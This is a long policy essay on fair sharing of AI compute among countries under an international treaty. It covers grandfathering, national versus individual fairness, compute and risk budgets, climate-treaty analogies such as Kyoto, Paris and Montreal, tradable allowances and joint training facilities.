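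Barnett warns that states expecting a ban might stockpile chips, and a promise to let them keep what they already have would give them another reason to do so. Developers would also rush to finish large training runs. The exemption should therefore cover only what states and developers had before negotiations began, although inspectors might struggle to prove when a secret run took place.

Payment is the least disruptive remedy because everyone could keep using the older models. The leader would hand over some or all of what it earns from others being barred from competing, which was $4 billion a year in the example above. Nobody would know the true figure, however. The leader would say that its customers stay because the model is good, and without new rivals, nobody could test this. A fixed fee on services that use exempt models would be easier to collect, but it could be far too high or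 too low. Payment also would not restore a country's ability to train models, and a leader might see the fee as the price of a permanent exemption.

### If a leader refuses to sign

All of these remedies need the leaders' agreement. An American government might accept a cap that leaves its companies' models in service but reject one that retires or heavily taxes them. Scher and colleagues consider American and Chinese participation essential. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Latecomers could therefore have to choose between an unfair cap and no cap.

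According to Bovens, grandfathering is commonly seen as a concession to the Mafia, which nobody considers fair but is better than a bloodbath. A latecomer that believes the danger is real has good reason to accept the deal. It should still insist on describing the exemption as a concession in the text and setting a date for reopening it. Otherwise the leader can later claim that the latecomers recognised the exemption as a right.

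The draft is much harsher on a latecomer that refuses. Countries outside the agreement could expect members to deny them chips and chipmaking equipment, and might face sanctions. If credible evidence showed that one was trying to build superintelligence, members could attack its data centres as a last resort. But the leaders also need the latecomers' cooperation. The cap works only if inspectors can find most of the world's chips, and Barnett warns that enough untracked hardware in uncooperative states would make this infeasible. If terms that favour the leaders drive latecomers away, the cap will fail to protect the leaders too.

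## Deciding whether fairness is owed to nations or to individuals

Leaders who want latecomers to join an agreement will have to offer them something, such as chips or access to models. Whether the offer is fair depends on whom it should treat equally. Treating states equally would give Malaysia and India the same amount, while treating persons equally would give India about forty times as much, because it has about forty times as many people. Treating peoples equally might give a separate share to a group such as Kenya's Endorois. The 1986 Declaration gives the right to development to both persons and peoples, so it doesn't settle the matter.

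The same choice affects who contributes. Suppose countries A and B each have ten people and an average income of 20. Everyone in A earns 20, while in B one person earns 110 and the other nine earn 10 each. A treaty bases contributions on income above 30. If negotiators use national averages, neither country owes anything. If they count individuals, A still owes nothing, but B has 110 − 30 = 80 units of income that count. Negotiators have to decide whose income to count before they can apply any formula for sharing costs.

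### The case for nations

The American philosopher John Rawls argued in 1971 that inequalities within a society are just only if they benefit its worst-off members. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), he declined to apply this principle to the world. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Distributive Justice* (2013) explains, he instead proposed eight principles for relations between "peoples", meaning societies with their own territory and government. One is a duty to assist peoples whose circumstances prevent them from having a decent government. That duty ends once every society can govern itself decently, even if large gaps in wealth remain.

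Rawls's main reason was that countries are largely responsible for their own wealth. He thought it depends mostly on their political culture and institutions, and on their decisions about saving, education and population. He saw no reason for a people that saved to compensate one that spent.

The Oxford political theorist David Miller argues in *Global Justice and Climate Change* (2008) that a treaty has to set emissions targets for states, and let each state divide the cost among its citizens, because no agency could enforce a separate target for every person on Earth. He also expects people to comply more readily with policies they have debated at home. He would exempt countries with endemic poverty, meaning those whose economies are too small to lift everyone out of poverty even with redistribution. The other countries would bear equal costs per person, measured in economic growth given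 up.

Country B would not qualify for the exemption if the poverty line were 15. Raising its nine poor citizens from 10 to 15 would cost 45, and its one rich citizen has 95 above the line. Miller would therefore expect B to contribute as much as A and leave B to decide who pays. He rejects proposals that charge unequal countries more to reach their rich citizens, because he thinks they covertly bring a wider egalitarian agenda into climate policy.

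Thomas Nagel argues that people owe one another economic justice only if they live under the same coercive institutions and those institutions act in their name. On his view, Americans can demand that Congress justify inequality to them, but Malaysians cannot. Nagel accepts a duty to prevent starvation and violence abroad, but he considers it humanitarian rather than a matter of justice.

This argument is awkward for a country that applies its laws abroad. Joshua Cohen and Charles Sabel point out that states cannot realistically leave the WTO, so its rules coerce people even though there is no world government. The American rule on data centres coerces more directly, since it binds operators in Johor who have no vote in Washington. Nagel's defenders can reply that if such coercion is wrong, the remedy is to stop it, and that it does not entitle Malaysians to an equal share of anything. That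 reply is good when a control is unjustified, but less satisfactory when the control has a sound security reason and will stay, because Malaysians then go on bearing a burden that another country imposed.

### The case for individuals

Critics of Rawls used his own theory against him. Thomas Pogge argued that nationality is an accident of birth, like race, sex or class, and Rawls would not let those accidents determine a person's prospects. Charles Beitz argued that international trade makes the world a single system of cooperation, whose rules should benefit its worst-off people wherever they live. In *International liberalism and distributive justice*, Beitz (1999) uses "social liberalism" for the rival view, which treats the nation-state as basic and supports transfers only as far as just domestic institutions need them.

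Brian Barry doubted that trade creates such strong duties, because prehistoric people exchanged pottery and weapons without joining a common enterprise. Simon Caney avoids this objection by leaving trade out. He imagines two societies, one rich and one poor, that have never had contact. A person in one has the same abilities, needs and willingness to work as a person in the other, and the richer of the two has done nothing to deserve more.

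Michael Blake tests this view by imagining a perfectly just world in which an island, Atlantis, rises from the sea, and its inhabitants each own a few diamonds. On Caney's view, the islanders would have to share the diamonds, and the world would have become unjust merely because people discovered richer neighbours. Many people find that hard to believe. But an AI leader that stops others from acquiring what it has is in a different position from the islanders.

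Those who think fairness is owed to individuals have a better reply to the argument from responsibility. Kok-Chor Tan notes that Rawls would respect the decisions of some undemocratic societies, whose members may be poor because of policies they had no part in choosing. National responsibility is more convincing where citizens can vote a government out, but even there it burdens people who voted against the policy or were too young to vote.

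The two sides disagree more about Malaysia than about Chad. Nearly all of them accept that rich countries should help people in severe poverty, whatever they call the duty. Malaysia is well above that level, so it is harder to use Rawls to argue that it is owed more than an end to unjustified obstruction. But he did consider inequality between peoples unjust when it stops them from dealing with one another as equals. Anwar's remark that Malaysia had "no other choice" suggests that the concentration of compute may already have this effect. Someone who rejects equal shares for individuals can therefore still object to that concentration.

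### Building national targets from individuals

A group of researchers based mainly at Princeton tried to combine the two approaches in climate policy. Their method appeared in 2009 in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, and Chakravarty, Chikkatur and colleagues (2008), in *Climate Policy Based on Individual Emissions*, set out the calculation in an earlier draft:

1. Use World Bank surveys to estimate how each country's income is distributed.
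2. Convert income into carbon dioxide emissions, assuming that richer people in a country emit more.
3. Project these emissions to 2030 and combine the countries into one world distribution. Without new policies, 8.1 billion people would emit 43 billion tonnes.
4. Choose a world target, here 30 billion tonnes.
5. Find the personal cap at which all emissions above it add up to the required cut of 13 billion tonnes. It comes to 10.8 tonnes a year, and 1.13 billion people exceed it.
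6. Add up the excess emissions of each country's residents. The total is that country's required cut.

| Region in 2030 | People above the cap | Share of population | Required cut (billion tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 267 million | 73% | 4.4 |
| Other OECD countries | 276 million | 30% | 2.1 |
| China | 300 million | 21% | 2.9 |
| Rest of the world | 284 million | 5% | 3.5 |

The method can also protect the poor. If the 2.7 billion people who emit less than one tonne a year could rise to that level, the cap would have to fall only to 9.6 tonnes to meet the same world target.

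The researcher Robert Socolow told Scientific American, in an interview for *Who's to Blame?*, that rich people in poor countries should not be able to "hide behind the poor people" there. Later data support his concern. The World Inequality Report (2022) estimates that the top tenth of emitters in East Asia produce 34 tonnes each, while the poorer half of North Americans produce about 10.

Princeton University's *New Princeton method may help allocate carbon emissions responsibility among nations* (2009) explains that individual emissions serve only to calculate the national target, so governments would not have to find or punish anyone. Chakravarty and colleagues expect many of the cheapest emissions cuts to come from people of modest means, for example through efficient apartment buildings for families moving to cities.

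This freedom means that the people who pay may not be the ones whose income created the duty. Suppose B owes 8 units, which is 10% of its 80, and its government charges all ten residents equally, so each pays 0.8. The nine poor people lose 8% of their income and the rich one loses 0.7%, although only the rich one's income created the bill. Miller would leave this to B's internal politics. Someone who thinks fairness is owed to individuals would want the treaty to prevent it, perhaps by exempting people below a minimum income.

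The estimates also depend on the accuracy of the surveys. Grubler and Pachauri (2009), in *Problems with burden-sharing proposal among one billion high emitters*, object that the method holds inequality within countries constant and assumes the same link between income and emissions everywhere. With the poverty provision, the method gives 2 million high emitters in India in 2030 and 354 million in China. Yet about 10 million Indians already lived like the Western European middle class, and another projection gave India 56 million cars by 2030. An error of this size could leave most of a country's rich people out of the count.

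Counting individuals does not guarantee generous treatment of the poor either, because the level of the cap can matter just as much. EcoEquity's *One billion high emitters* (2009) agrees that the rich should pay wherever they live, but objects that the cap lets them keep nearly three times the 3.75 tonnes that equal shares would allow. It also objects that the method ignores past emissions and ability to pay. Chakravarty and colleagues meant past emissions to be a separate matter, but that does not answer the objection about the cap.

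### Who benefits when a country gets access

The method only partly applies to AI. With good household data, negotiators could estimate how much chip time each person's use of AI takes, and then find heavy users in every country. They could not divide up a training run the same way, because one model may serve a billion people. Counting by individual is therefore more useful for sharing access and costs than for deciding which country may train a large model.

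Looking at individuals shows inequalities that national totals hide. *Legal Infrastructure for Inclusive Tech Development* (Effoduh, Eze and Ufot, 2024) reports that Africa has 18% of the world's people and less than 1% of its data-centre capacity. A large new data centre in an African capital would raise the second figure, but the paper also notes that only about 30% of rural people in sub-Saharan Africa have electricity, against 81% in its cities. Banks and ministries might use the new centre every day while most of the population gained nothing.

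The government may also use its access against its people. Pogge criticises the rule that anyone who controls a country can sell its resources and borrow in its name, since it rewards those who seize power. Leif Wenar goes further and says that rulers who sell a nation's oil without its consent are thieves. A ruler who obtains chips in the people's name and uses them to identify protesters is in some ways worse, because the chips themselves become a means of repression.

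Ordinary people in leading countries don't automatically benefit either. *The UN Says AI Is a Matter of Choice. Whose Choice, Exactly?* (King's Global Affairs, 2026) describes work by Juan Grigera of King's College London, including his example of a council officer who used to write replies to residents and may end up approving a machine's text. If the American government paid latecomers out of general taxation, an American in the same job would help pay for gains that went mostly to shareholders. Those who think fairness is owed to nations can fairly answer that Congress could tax the shareholders instead.

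Companies complicate both positions, since a handful of American firms own most of the world's AI compute. Suppose a data centre in Johor has 10,000 chips, of which American companies own 8,000 and Malaysians own the rest, and Malaysian customers use 500. Under a national cap, Malaysia would be counted as having 10,000 chips by location, 2,000 by ownership or 500 by use. Counting by location would use up Malaysia's allowance on chips that mostly serve foreign customers. Counting by use comes closest to measuring what Malaysians gain as users, but it leaves out wages and taxes from the site.

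*Mitigation Duties* observes that scholars of climate ethics, too, have concentrated on individuals and states, and proposes studying large fossil-fuel companies as well. An AI treaty could require the biggest cloud companies to set aside computing time for latecomers. States would still have to sign and enforce the treaty, but the duty would fall on the companies that have the chips.

### Compromises and conditions

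The simplest compromise is to give shares to states but base each share on the state's population or its people's needs. This keeps the advantages Miller describes and stops a small state from claiming as much as a huge one. It works well if the government passes the benefit on, but otherwise a large poor population only increases what its rulers receive.

Conditions on use are meant to deal with that. Effoduh and colleagues propose judging AI arrangements by who benefits, who bears the costs, who has a say in technical standards and whether local skills improve. They also suggest that governments could require data centres to reserve some discounted capacity for education or public services. A treaty could make this a condition of the transfer and require the recipient to publish who used the computing time. These terms are easier to check than a promise to use chips only for good purposes,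 because the same chips can translate medical leaflets and search camera footage on the same day.

Suppliers could also bypass the government and give computing time directly to universities, hospitals and local firms. This makes sense where a government is repressive. But if an elected government has its own plan for AI, bypassing it replaces the voters' priorities with the supplier's.

Latecomer governments may object that all such conditions are paternalistic. Police in rich countries use AI too, and no foreign donor inspects them. The philosopher Shuk Ying Chan, who draws on the ideas of decolonisation leaders, treats hierarchy between rich and poor countries as a wrong in itself. American officials approving each use of a Kenyan data centre would be an obvious example of such hierarchy.

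Paternalism means overriding people's choices for their own good. A ban on tracking protesters doesn't override the protesters' choices, because they never agreed to be tracked. A rule that Kenya must use its computing time for farming instead of film-making does override a choice, one that Kenyans are better placed to make than the supplier. Even Rawls, who wanted peoples to respect one another's decisions, included human rights among his eight principles. A ban on repression is therefore acceptable whether fairness is owed to nations or to individuals, while conditions on a country's economic priorities are much harder to defend.

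The objection has more force when access is compensation for a restriction, because someone who repays a debt has no right to tell the lender how to spend the money. But paying a ruler who keeps everything does not settle a debt owed to a people. The leading nation is therefore justified in setting terms that ensure the benefit reaches the public, though it has little say over what the public does with it.

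Leaders could make such terms more acceptable by applying the same ban on repression to their own police and letting recipients choose some of the inspectors. Leaders also need a penalty that does not hurt the people the terms protect. If an interior ministry breaks the rules, the supplier of an online service can close the ministry's accounts and keep the hospitals' accounts open. This is much harder with chips already in the country, because whoever controls the building that houses them can switch them from one use to another.

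## Dividing a limited amount of computing power or risk

A treaty can give countries shares of computing power only if there is a fixed total to share, and most proposed limits on AI don't create one. If a treaty bans training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP, India can train below that limit without leaving any less for Brazil. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Four would ban individual runs above a limit set between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ FLOP, and the other four don't specify the limit. The comparison lists no national shares for any of the eight.

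There would be a fixed total of computing power to divide if a treaty limited how many chips the world makes, as the draft by Scher and colleagues would allow, or how much training all developers together may do in a year. The purpose of such a limit would be to slow AI progress as a whole. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a scenario in which the US and China delay superintelligence until 2040. One commenter on it would restrict the world's supply of compute and thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years.

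Nobody seems to have published a plan for dividing a limited amount of computing power or risk among countries. In the closest proposal, Christoph's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026), a regulator would cap the compute available for high-stakes training, and developers would hold tradable permits. Bornstein and Bedi's *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) would also give allowances to companies, but only for running models, because they consider a cap on total development compute unrealistic. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), countries other than the US and China get data centres, access to AI and a share of the wealth in the AI Futures Project's scenario, but no quota.

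The American government came close to dividing computing power among countries in 2025 with the AI Diffusion Rule, which set the same cap for India and Chad although India has about 70 times as many people. But the rule set no world total and no cap for the United States.

### Compute budgets and risk budgets

A compute budget is the total FLOP that all developers together may use for training in a given period. Inspectors could enforce one because they can measure compute by examining operations per second or memory, as the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes. Negotiators would first have to agree on what to count.

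The size of a budget can depend heavily on what is counted. *Tracking country-level mitigation progress using NGHGI-consistent carbon budgets* (Weber, Brunner and Knutti, 2026) recalculated how much carbon dioxide the world can still emit with an even chance of keeping warming below 1.5 °C. Matching the budget to the way governments count emissions from land, aviation and shipping shrank the 2024 figure by 47%, to 109 billion tonnes. An AI budget could also change greatly depending on whether it counts failed experiments, later fine-tuning, and the use of one model to produce training data for another.

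A risk budget is the total chance of catastrophe that a society permits. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) treats it as an amount of risk that a developer may spend on different abilities, such as coding, as long as the sum stays within the limit. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* gives an example in which three companies may each run about a 1% risk of an irreversible AI takeover every month. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one company causes a takeover within 17 months is:

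1 − 0.99^(3 × 17) ≈ 40%

The project's numbers are only illustrative. In its example, assessors estimate a 75% risk if companies go at full speed and around 40% if the US limits risk while staying ahead of China. The project says it is highly uncertain about how fast AI will advance and how hard it will be to make it safe, and admits that the monthly limit is enormously high. By comparison, the American aviation regulator allows a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

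Engineers can support the aviation figure with tests of parts and records of millions of flights. An AI takeover has never happened, so assessors have no such record and must base their estimates on judgement. AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that governments should not base decisions on these estimates. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that none of the AI companies it evaluated states its risk tolerance as a probability multiplied by a severity. OpenAI, for instance, calls a harm severe if it kills or badly injures thousands of people or does economic damage running to hundreds of billions of dollars, but doesn't make clear what probability of such harm it would accept.

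This is a particular problem for latecomers, because whoever chose the assessors would largely decide what each country could do. A Kenyan inspector can check a count of chips but would have to take most of a risk estimate on trust. One online proposal, *Risk Contracts*, would give each person alive in 2016 an equal existential risk allowance of 10⁻¹⁵, or about seven in a million for the whole world, but it is hard to see how anyone could measure one person's share.

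Christoph's permits combine a compute budget with a risk budget. They are in units of compute, and the number a developer needs is the compute used in a run times a multiplier, which is lower for developers with better safeguards. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need permits for 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP at a multiplier of 0.8, or 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP at a multiplier of 1.5. A latecomer's first laboratory could easily start with a high multiplier because it has no safety record and few local evaluators. Christoph would reduce this disadvantage by auctioning permits and spending some of the money on audit capacity in countries that lack it.

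### The main sharing rules

The simplest rule gives each country its present share:

share = country's current compute ÷ world's current compute

This is grandfathering, and the best argument for it is that sudden change is disruptive. Negotiators often use it. Vågerö, Inderberg and Zeyringer (2024) note that it featured in the Kyoto Protocol, the first treaty with binding emissions targets, and in the EU's carbon market.

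Equal shares per person use population instead:

share = country's population ÷ world population

The argument for dividing a common resource equally is that nobody has a better claim to it than anyone else. But equal shares don't account for differences in what people need and already have. A country with no electricity to run chips would get the same amount as one with half-empty data centres.

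Contraction and convergence moves gradually from the first rule to the second. The London-based Global Commons Institute promoted it for emissions in the 1990s. The world total shrinks every year, while national shares converge on equality per person by an agreed date:

share = (1 − w) × share by current use + w × share by population

Here w rises from 0 to 1 over the transition. The transition's length matters a great deal, because a leader that delays the final date by twenty years keeps most of its advantage for much longer.

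The American philosopher Henry Shue argued in 1993 that these formulas leave out what emissions are for. It is unfair to make poor people give up emissions that they need for food and warmth so that rich people can keep their luxuries. A rule based on this would meet basic needs before dividing anything else:

allowance = basic amount per person × population + share of what remains

Training a leading AI model is hardly subsistence, but running one in a clinic with no doctor might be. The basic amount should therefore cover running models, and the sums are larger than they look. Bornstein and Bedi estimate that a typical query to a large model takes about 8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. If 5.4 billion people in latecomer countries each made ten queries a day, they would use:

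5.4 × 10⁹ × 10 × 365 × 8 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP a year

That would take about 1.25 million H100s running at 40% of their peak, or 7% of the world's AI compute. Smaller models would need much less, though chips used to answer queries often run below 40%. The chips would not need to be in the same country as the people making the queries.

Greenhouse Development Rights is a more elaborate proposal for sharing the cost of climate policy. Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Right to Development in a Climate Constrained World* starts from a global poverty line of $16 a day, roughly $6,000 a year, and adds half to reach a "development threshold" of $9,000. People below the threshold owe nothing. A country's capacity is the sum of all individual income above it, and its responsibility is its past emissions, leaving out those from consumption below the threshold. This puts Shue's distinction into practice,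 because emissions from cooking or subsistence rice farming don't count, while those from jet travel do. The index combines the two:

index = a × share of world capacity + (1 − a) × share of world responsibility

The weight a is open to negotiation. The index gives a country's share of the burden, so a further step is needed to find its allowance:

allowance = expected use without a limit − index × total cut

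### An illustration with four blocs

The figures below are round numbers that illustrate the rules, and no government or researcher has proposed this division. The leader's 75% share of compute and the follower's 15% match the shares that the Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) gives for the United States and China.

| Bloc | People | Income | Share by current use | Equal shares per person | Even blend |
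|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 0.35 billion | $30 trillion | 75% | 4% | 40% |
| Follower | 1.4 billion | $20 trillion | 15% | 18% | 16% |
| Other rich countries | 0.85 billion | $35 trillion | 8% | 11% | 9% |
| Latecomers | 5.4 billion | $25 trillion | 2% | 68% | 35% |

The even blend sets w at 0.5, the halfway point of convergence. The latecomers' share varies by a factor of more than thirty depending on the rule, while the follower's share hardly changes. China would therefore gain little from arguing about the formula and might care more about the size of the total.

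Climate budgets are just as sensitive to the choice of rule. Weber and colleagues find that this choice often affects a country's carbon budget more than their large accounting correction does. By their measures of a fair share, the United States used up its budget for limiting warming to 1.5 °C around 2000, while Nigeria still has some of its budget left under every rule they tested.

To apply the Greenhouse Development Rights index to AI, suppose that the blocs would do 20 leading training runs a year without a limit, in proportion to their current compute, and that a treaty allows only ten. For simplicity, this example uses current compute as a proxy for responsibility. It measures capacity by each bloc's average income and gives the two equal weight.

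| Bloc | Expected runs | Share of the cut | Runs allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 15 | 5.9 | 9.1 |
| Follower | 3 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Other rich countries | 1.6 | 2.6 | −1.0 |
| Latecomers | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The latecomers bear almost none of the cut, as the framework intends, but they get only 3% of the permitted training runs because they were expected to do so few. The leader bears the most and still gets 91%. The other rich countries would have to cut more training than they planned to do, which is possible only if they pay others to cut. Using national averages also exempts rich people in latecomer countries, whom the framework would count, but this doesn't explain the result. Because the formula starts from expected use, it protects a poor country from new burdens without giving it a larger share, which makes it much better suited to dividing costs than compute.

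### Where the carbon comparison breaks down

A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it is emitted. *Multiscale Orientation Values for Biodiversity, Climate and Water* (Kulionis, Froemelt and Pfister, 2021) contrasts this with water use, where the harm depends on the river basin. In AI training, a FLOP used on a weather model is far less dangerous than one used on a model that can design viruses, and ten small runs may be much safer than one run ten times as large. A cap on total computing power is therefore a crude way to prevent a catastrophe, so a treaty with one would probably also need a limit on each run.

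Carbon dioxide also stays in the atmosphere for centuries, while a chip is out of date within a few years. Leaders' early purchases therefore don't use up compute that latecomers could have had in 2040. This weakens the argument that leaders should take a smaller share of future compute to make up for their past use. But leaders still have the models, income and experience they gained from their old chips, and these give latecomers a clearer claim to assistance than to extra compute.

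As algorithms become more efficient, a fixed share of compute produces more ability. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling by two-thirds a year, a run that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today will need about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years. If danger depends on ability, regulators would have to keep cutting the compute budget to maintain the same protection. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) finds that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow these efficiency gains dramatically. Astral Codex Ten similarly argues that training which takes a city-sized data centre today may eventually need only university hardware.

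A shrinking computing budget is fair to latecomers only if they also have the better methods for using it. If American companies keep their methods secret, a country that waits ten years for its full share will get that share of a much smaller total and will have only old techniques for using it.

Convergence is easier for compute than for emissions because permitted compute can grow if safety research succeeds. Suppose the total doubles from 10²⁷ to 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP while the leader's share falls from 75% to 40%. The leader's allowance still rises slightly, from 7.5 × 10²⁶ to 8 × 10²⁶, and the latecomers' grows from 2 × 10²⁵ to 7 × 10²⁶. Leaders could therefore promise latecomers most of any future growth without giving up any compute they now use.

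### When a share is too small to use

Training runs can't be divided like emissions permits, because half a run doesn't produce half of a leading model. If a treaty allows 10²⁷ FLOP a year and a leading run needs 10²⁶, there is room for ten runs, but the latecomers' 2% share covers only a fifth of one. Bornstein and Bedi report that the largest real runs are approaching 10²⁷ FLOP, so the same budget might cover only a single run at the frontier.

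More generous rules would still leave most countries with too little computing power for a leading training run. With equal shares per person, India could do nearly two such runs a year by itself, but Malaysia, with about 35 million people, would get 4.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 4% of what one run needs. The leading bloc would get less than half of what a run needs, which is one reason to expect it to reject the rule.

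A small share of computing power is still useful. Malaysia's share would be enough to train DeepSeek-V3 once, and adapting an existing model takes far less. A small share is a problem for a country that wants to compete at the frontier, where *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) predicts that only a few companies will do leading training runs, and only once or twice a year.

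Countries can get round the problem by pooling their shares. The Paris Peace Forum argues that mid-sized economies could build a competitive frontier model if they combined their computing infrastructure, talent and data. In the illustration, the 8% held by other rich countries and the latecomers' 2% would together be enough for exactly one leading run a year. But the rich partners would supply four-fifths of the compute and probably more of the engineers. They could easily end up choosing the model's languages and who may use it, unless the latecomers settled those terms before contributing.

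Taking turns avoids the need to agree on a shared model. If five groups of countries were each entitled to a fifth of a training run a year, each group could instead have a full run every five years. The last group would wait four years, although by then better methods might make its run as productive as one with 81 times the compute in the first year. The groups that went early would have less reason to stay in the agreement. If engineers from every group worked on every run, the groups still waiting would get some benefit, and the groups that had finished would have a reason to stay.

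### Selling a share

Tradable shares would let a country that can't use its allowance sell it to one that can. Bornstein and Bedi's model helps to explain what would happen. A company gains from using more FLOP, but each additional one helps less. It pays a for each FLOP it uses, and can buy or sell allowances at a price b. The amount it chooses to use is:

x = (k ÷ (a + b))^(1/(k + 1))

where k describes how quickly the gains from extra compute tail off. The company's own allowance doesn't appear in the formula. With k = 1 and both prices at 0.01, a company that receives 2 units and one that receives 20 will each use about 7. The first buys 5 and the second sells 13. Trade therefore separates who receives compute from who uses it, and the sharing rule mainly decides who gets paid.

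This is good for a country that wants money but not for one that wants to learn how to train models. The formula also assumes that companies can afford the allowances they want and that any amount of compute is useful. Both assumptions are doubtful for a poor country trying to assemble one large run. If a leading developer would pay $1 billion for the right to do one more run, the latecomers' 3.5 runs under the even blend would bring in $3.5 billion a year, or about 65 cents per person. With so few possible buyers, the price could be lower.

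If leading countries negotiated too large a compute budget, nobody would need to buy latecomers' shares, so relying on income from selling them is risky. Christoph recounts a similar problem in the EU's carbon market, where governments at first handed out too many permits and the price crashed. They later tightened the cap, and emissions under the scheme have fallen by about 47%.

Bornstein and Bedi prefer that regulators hand out allowances by benchmarking, which multiplies a company's current output by an efficiency standard and an assistance factor. They argue that giving OpenAI the same allowance as a small newcomer would be unfair because OpenAI would have to turn users away. But under benchmarking, a company with no output gets no allowance, no matter how efficient it is or how large its assistance factor. A scheme for latecomers would need to reserve some allowances for new entrants.

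### A joint facility and the safety objection

The remaining option is to train some models in a facility that many countries own together. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists a joint AI megaproject among the possible uses of compute allocation, along with redistributing AI development across countries. *Taking control* (2023) recommends a multinational institution that would enforce a compute cap and study how to control powerful AI.

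If every bloc gave such a facility a fifth of its current-use share, the facility would have enough compute for two leading runs a year, with three-quarters of it supplied by the leader. Latecomers could use the resulting models without assembling a run of their own, and their engineers could learn by working there. But the leader would probably want control in proportion to its contribution, and whichever government hosted the facility could cut the others off.

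The main safety objection to spreading compute more widely is that more developers may mean more risk. If each developer has an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, the chance that at least one does is about 3% with three developers and nearly 10% with ten. New laboratories are also likely to have less experience, and each is another place from which someone could steal a dangerous model.

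This calculation assumes that every new developer adds new runs. With a fixed compute budget, there are ten leading runs however the treaty divides them. Moving three of them from the leader to India adds little risk if the danger comes mainly from the runs themselves, but it could add a lot if the danger comes mainly from weak security or inexperienced staff. Inspectors could examine India's safeguards before a run started and hold American laboratories to the same standard.

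A fixed risk budget would create a sharper conflict. If society permitted a total risk of 3% a month, three developers could each have 1%, but three more would cut each share to 0.5%. The existing developers would then have a strong reason to call every newcomer unsafe. They would have less reason to oppose a joint facility that replaced several national projects, because it would reduce the number of developers while letting more countries take part.

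## Setting different duties and deadlines for different countries

A treaty with no fixed total to divide can still give some countries lighter duties, later deadlines or money to cover the cost of complying. Environmental treaties have done this for almost forty years, mostly under the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities (CBDR), and several groups now want to apply that principle to AI.

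### Two reasons for unequal duties

Governments agreed on the best-known wording of CBDR in Principle 7 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). The principle bases CBDR on states' "different contributions to global environmental degradation". In it, developed countries accept a special responsibility because of the pressure their societies put on the environment and "the technologies and financial resources they command".

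The country with the heavier duty can differ depending on whether duties are based on past contribution or present capacity. Ukraine's heavy industry emitted a great deal of carbon dioxide in Soviet times, but Singapore is now much richer, so Ukraine would have the heavier duty based on past contribution and Singapore would have it based on capacity.

The UN climate convention, also from 1992, uses both reasons. In the preamble to the *Convention on Climate Change*, governments noted that developed countries had produced most past and current emissions, and that developing countries' share would grow as they met their needs. Article 3, in the UNFCCC's *Full Text of the Convention*, adds "respective capabilities" to the principle, and developed countries should therefore take the lead. Kriebitz and colleagues stress capacity, and treat CBDR as an example of tying a state's legal duties to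 what it can do.

### Kyoto's lists

The Kyoto Protocol set emissions limits only for countries on a list called Annex I. According to the Centre for International Law's *1997 Kyoto Protocol to the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change* (1997), these countries had to cut their combined emissions to at least 5% below 1990 levels in 2008–2012. Each country's allowance was:

allowance for the five years = 1990 emissions × agreed percentage × 5

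Under the Kyoto Protocol, a country that emitted 100 million tonnes in 1990 and accepted a target of 93% of that level could emit 465 million tonnes over the five years from 2008 to 2012. Article 10 ruled out new commitments for countries without targets. Rich countries also had to pay the full agreed cost of developing countries' emissions inventories.

Annex I mainly listed the 1992 members of the OECD, a group of rich economies, plus Russia and much of Eastern Europe. It included Ukraine but not Singapore. A country could be added later only with its approval, and few countries wanted a limit on their emissions. China never had a Kyoto limit, although its emissions roughly quadrupled between 1990 and 2012 and passed those of the United States in about 2006.

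The exemption for developing countries helped turn the United States against the Kyoto Protocol. In July 1997, five months before the Kyoto conference, the Senate voted 95–0 against any agreement that bound the US without also binding developing countries in the same period. The resolution also opposed any agreement that would seriously harm the US economy, so the exemption was not the only obstacle. The US never ratified the protocol. Canada withdrew in 2012, and Japan, New Zealand and Russia took no targets for the second round, according to Surf Wiki. The amendment that created the second round entered into force on 31 December 2020, the day that round ended.

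All 36 countries that took part in the whole first round of the Kyoto Protocol met their emissions limits, although nine had to use credits from abroad, and the collapse of Eastern European industry after 1990 made the joint target much easier to meet. The world's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels still rose by about half between 1990 and 2012. Kyoto's binding limits covered too few of the countries whose emissions were growing.

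### Paris's pledges

The Paris Agreement dropped the lists for emissions cuts. Under Article 4, each country writes its own plan, submits a new one every five years, and should go further each time (Centre for International Law, *2015 Paris Agreement*, 2015). Developed countries should make absolute cuts across their whole economies, while the agreement encourages developing countries to move towards such targets. The least developed countries and small islands may submit plans that reflect their special circumstances.

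Governments also added the words "in the light of different national circumstances" to CBDR. The Third World Network traces this wording to a 2014 joint statement by China and the US. The wording allows a country's duties to grow as it gets richer, without a dispute over which list it belongs on. Rajamani, in *Ambition and Differentiation in the 2015 Paris Agreement*, calls this a "nuanced form of differentiation" and notes that the binding duties on emissions concern conduct. A country has to submit a plan and pursue it, but it doesn't break the agreement by missing its target.

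Nearly every country joined on these terms. But a reluctant government can pledge little, and the United States has withdrawn twice despite the flexible wording.

### The Montreal Protocol

The most successful example, the Montreal Protocol of 1987, predates the Rio Declaration. It phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once common in refrigerators and spray cans. The protocol used a measurement to decide which developing countries got more time. Under UNEP's *Article 5*, a developing country could delay its main obligations by ten years if it consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of the listed chemicals per person per year, either when it joined or at any time until 1 January 1999.

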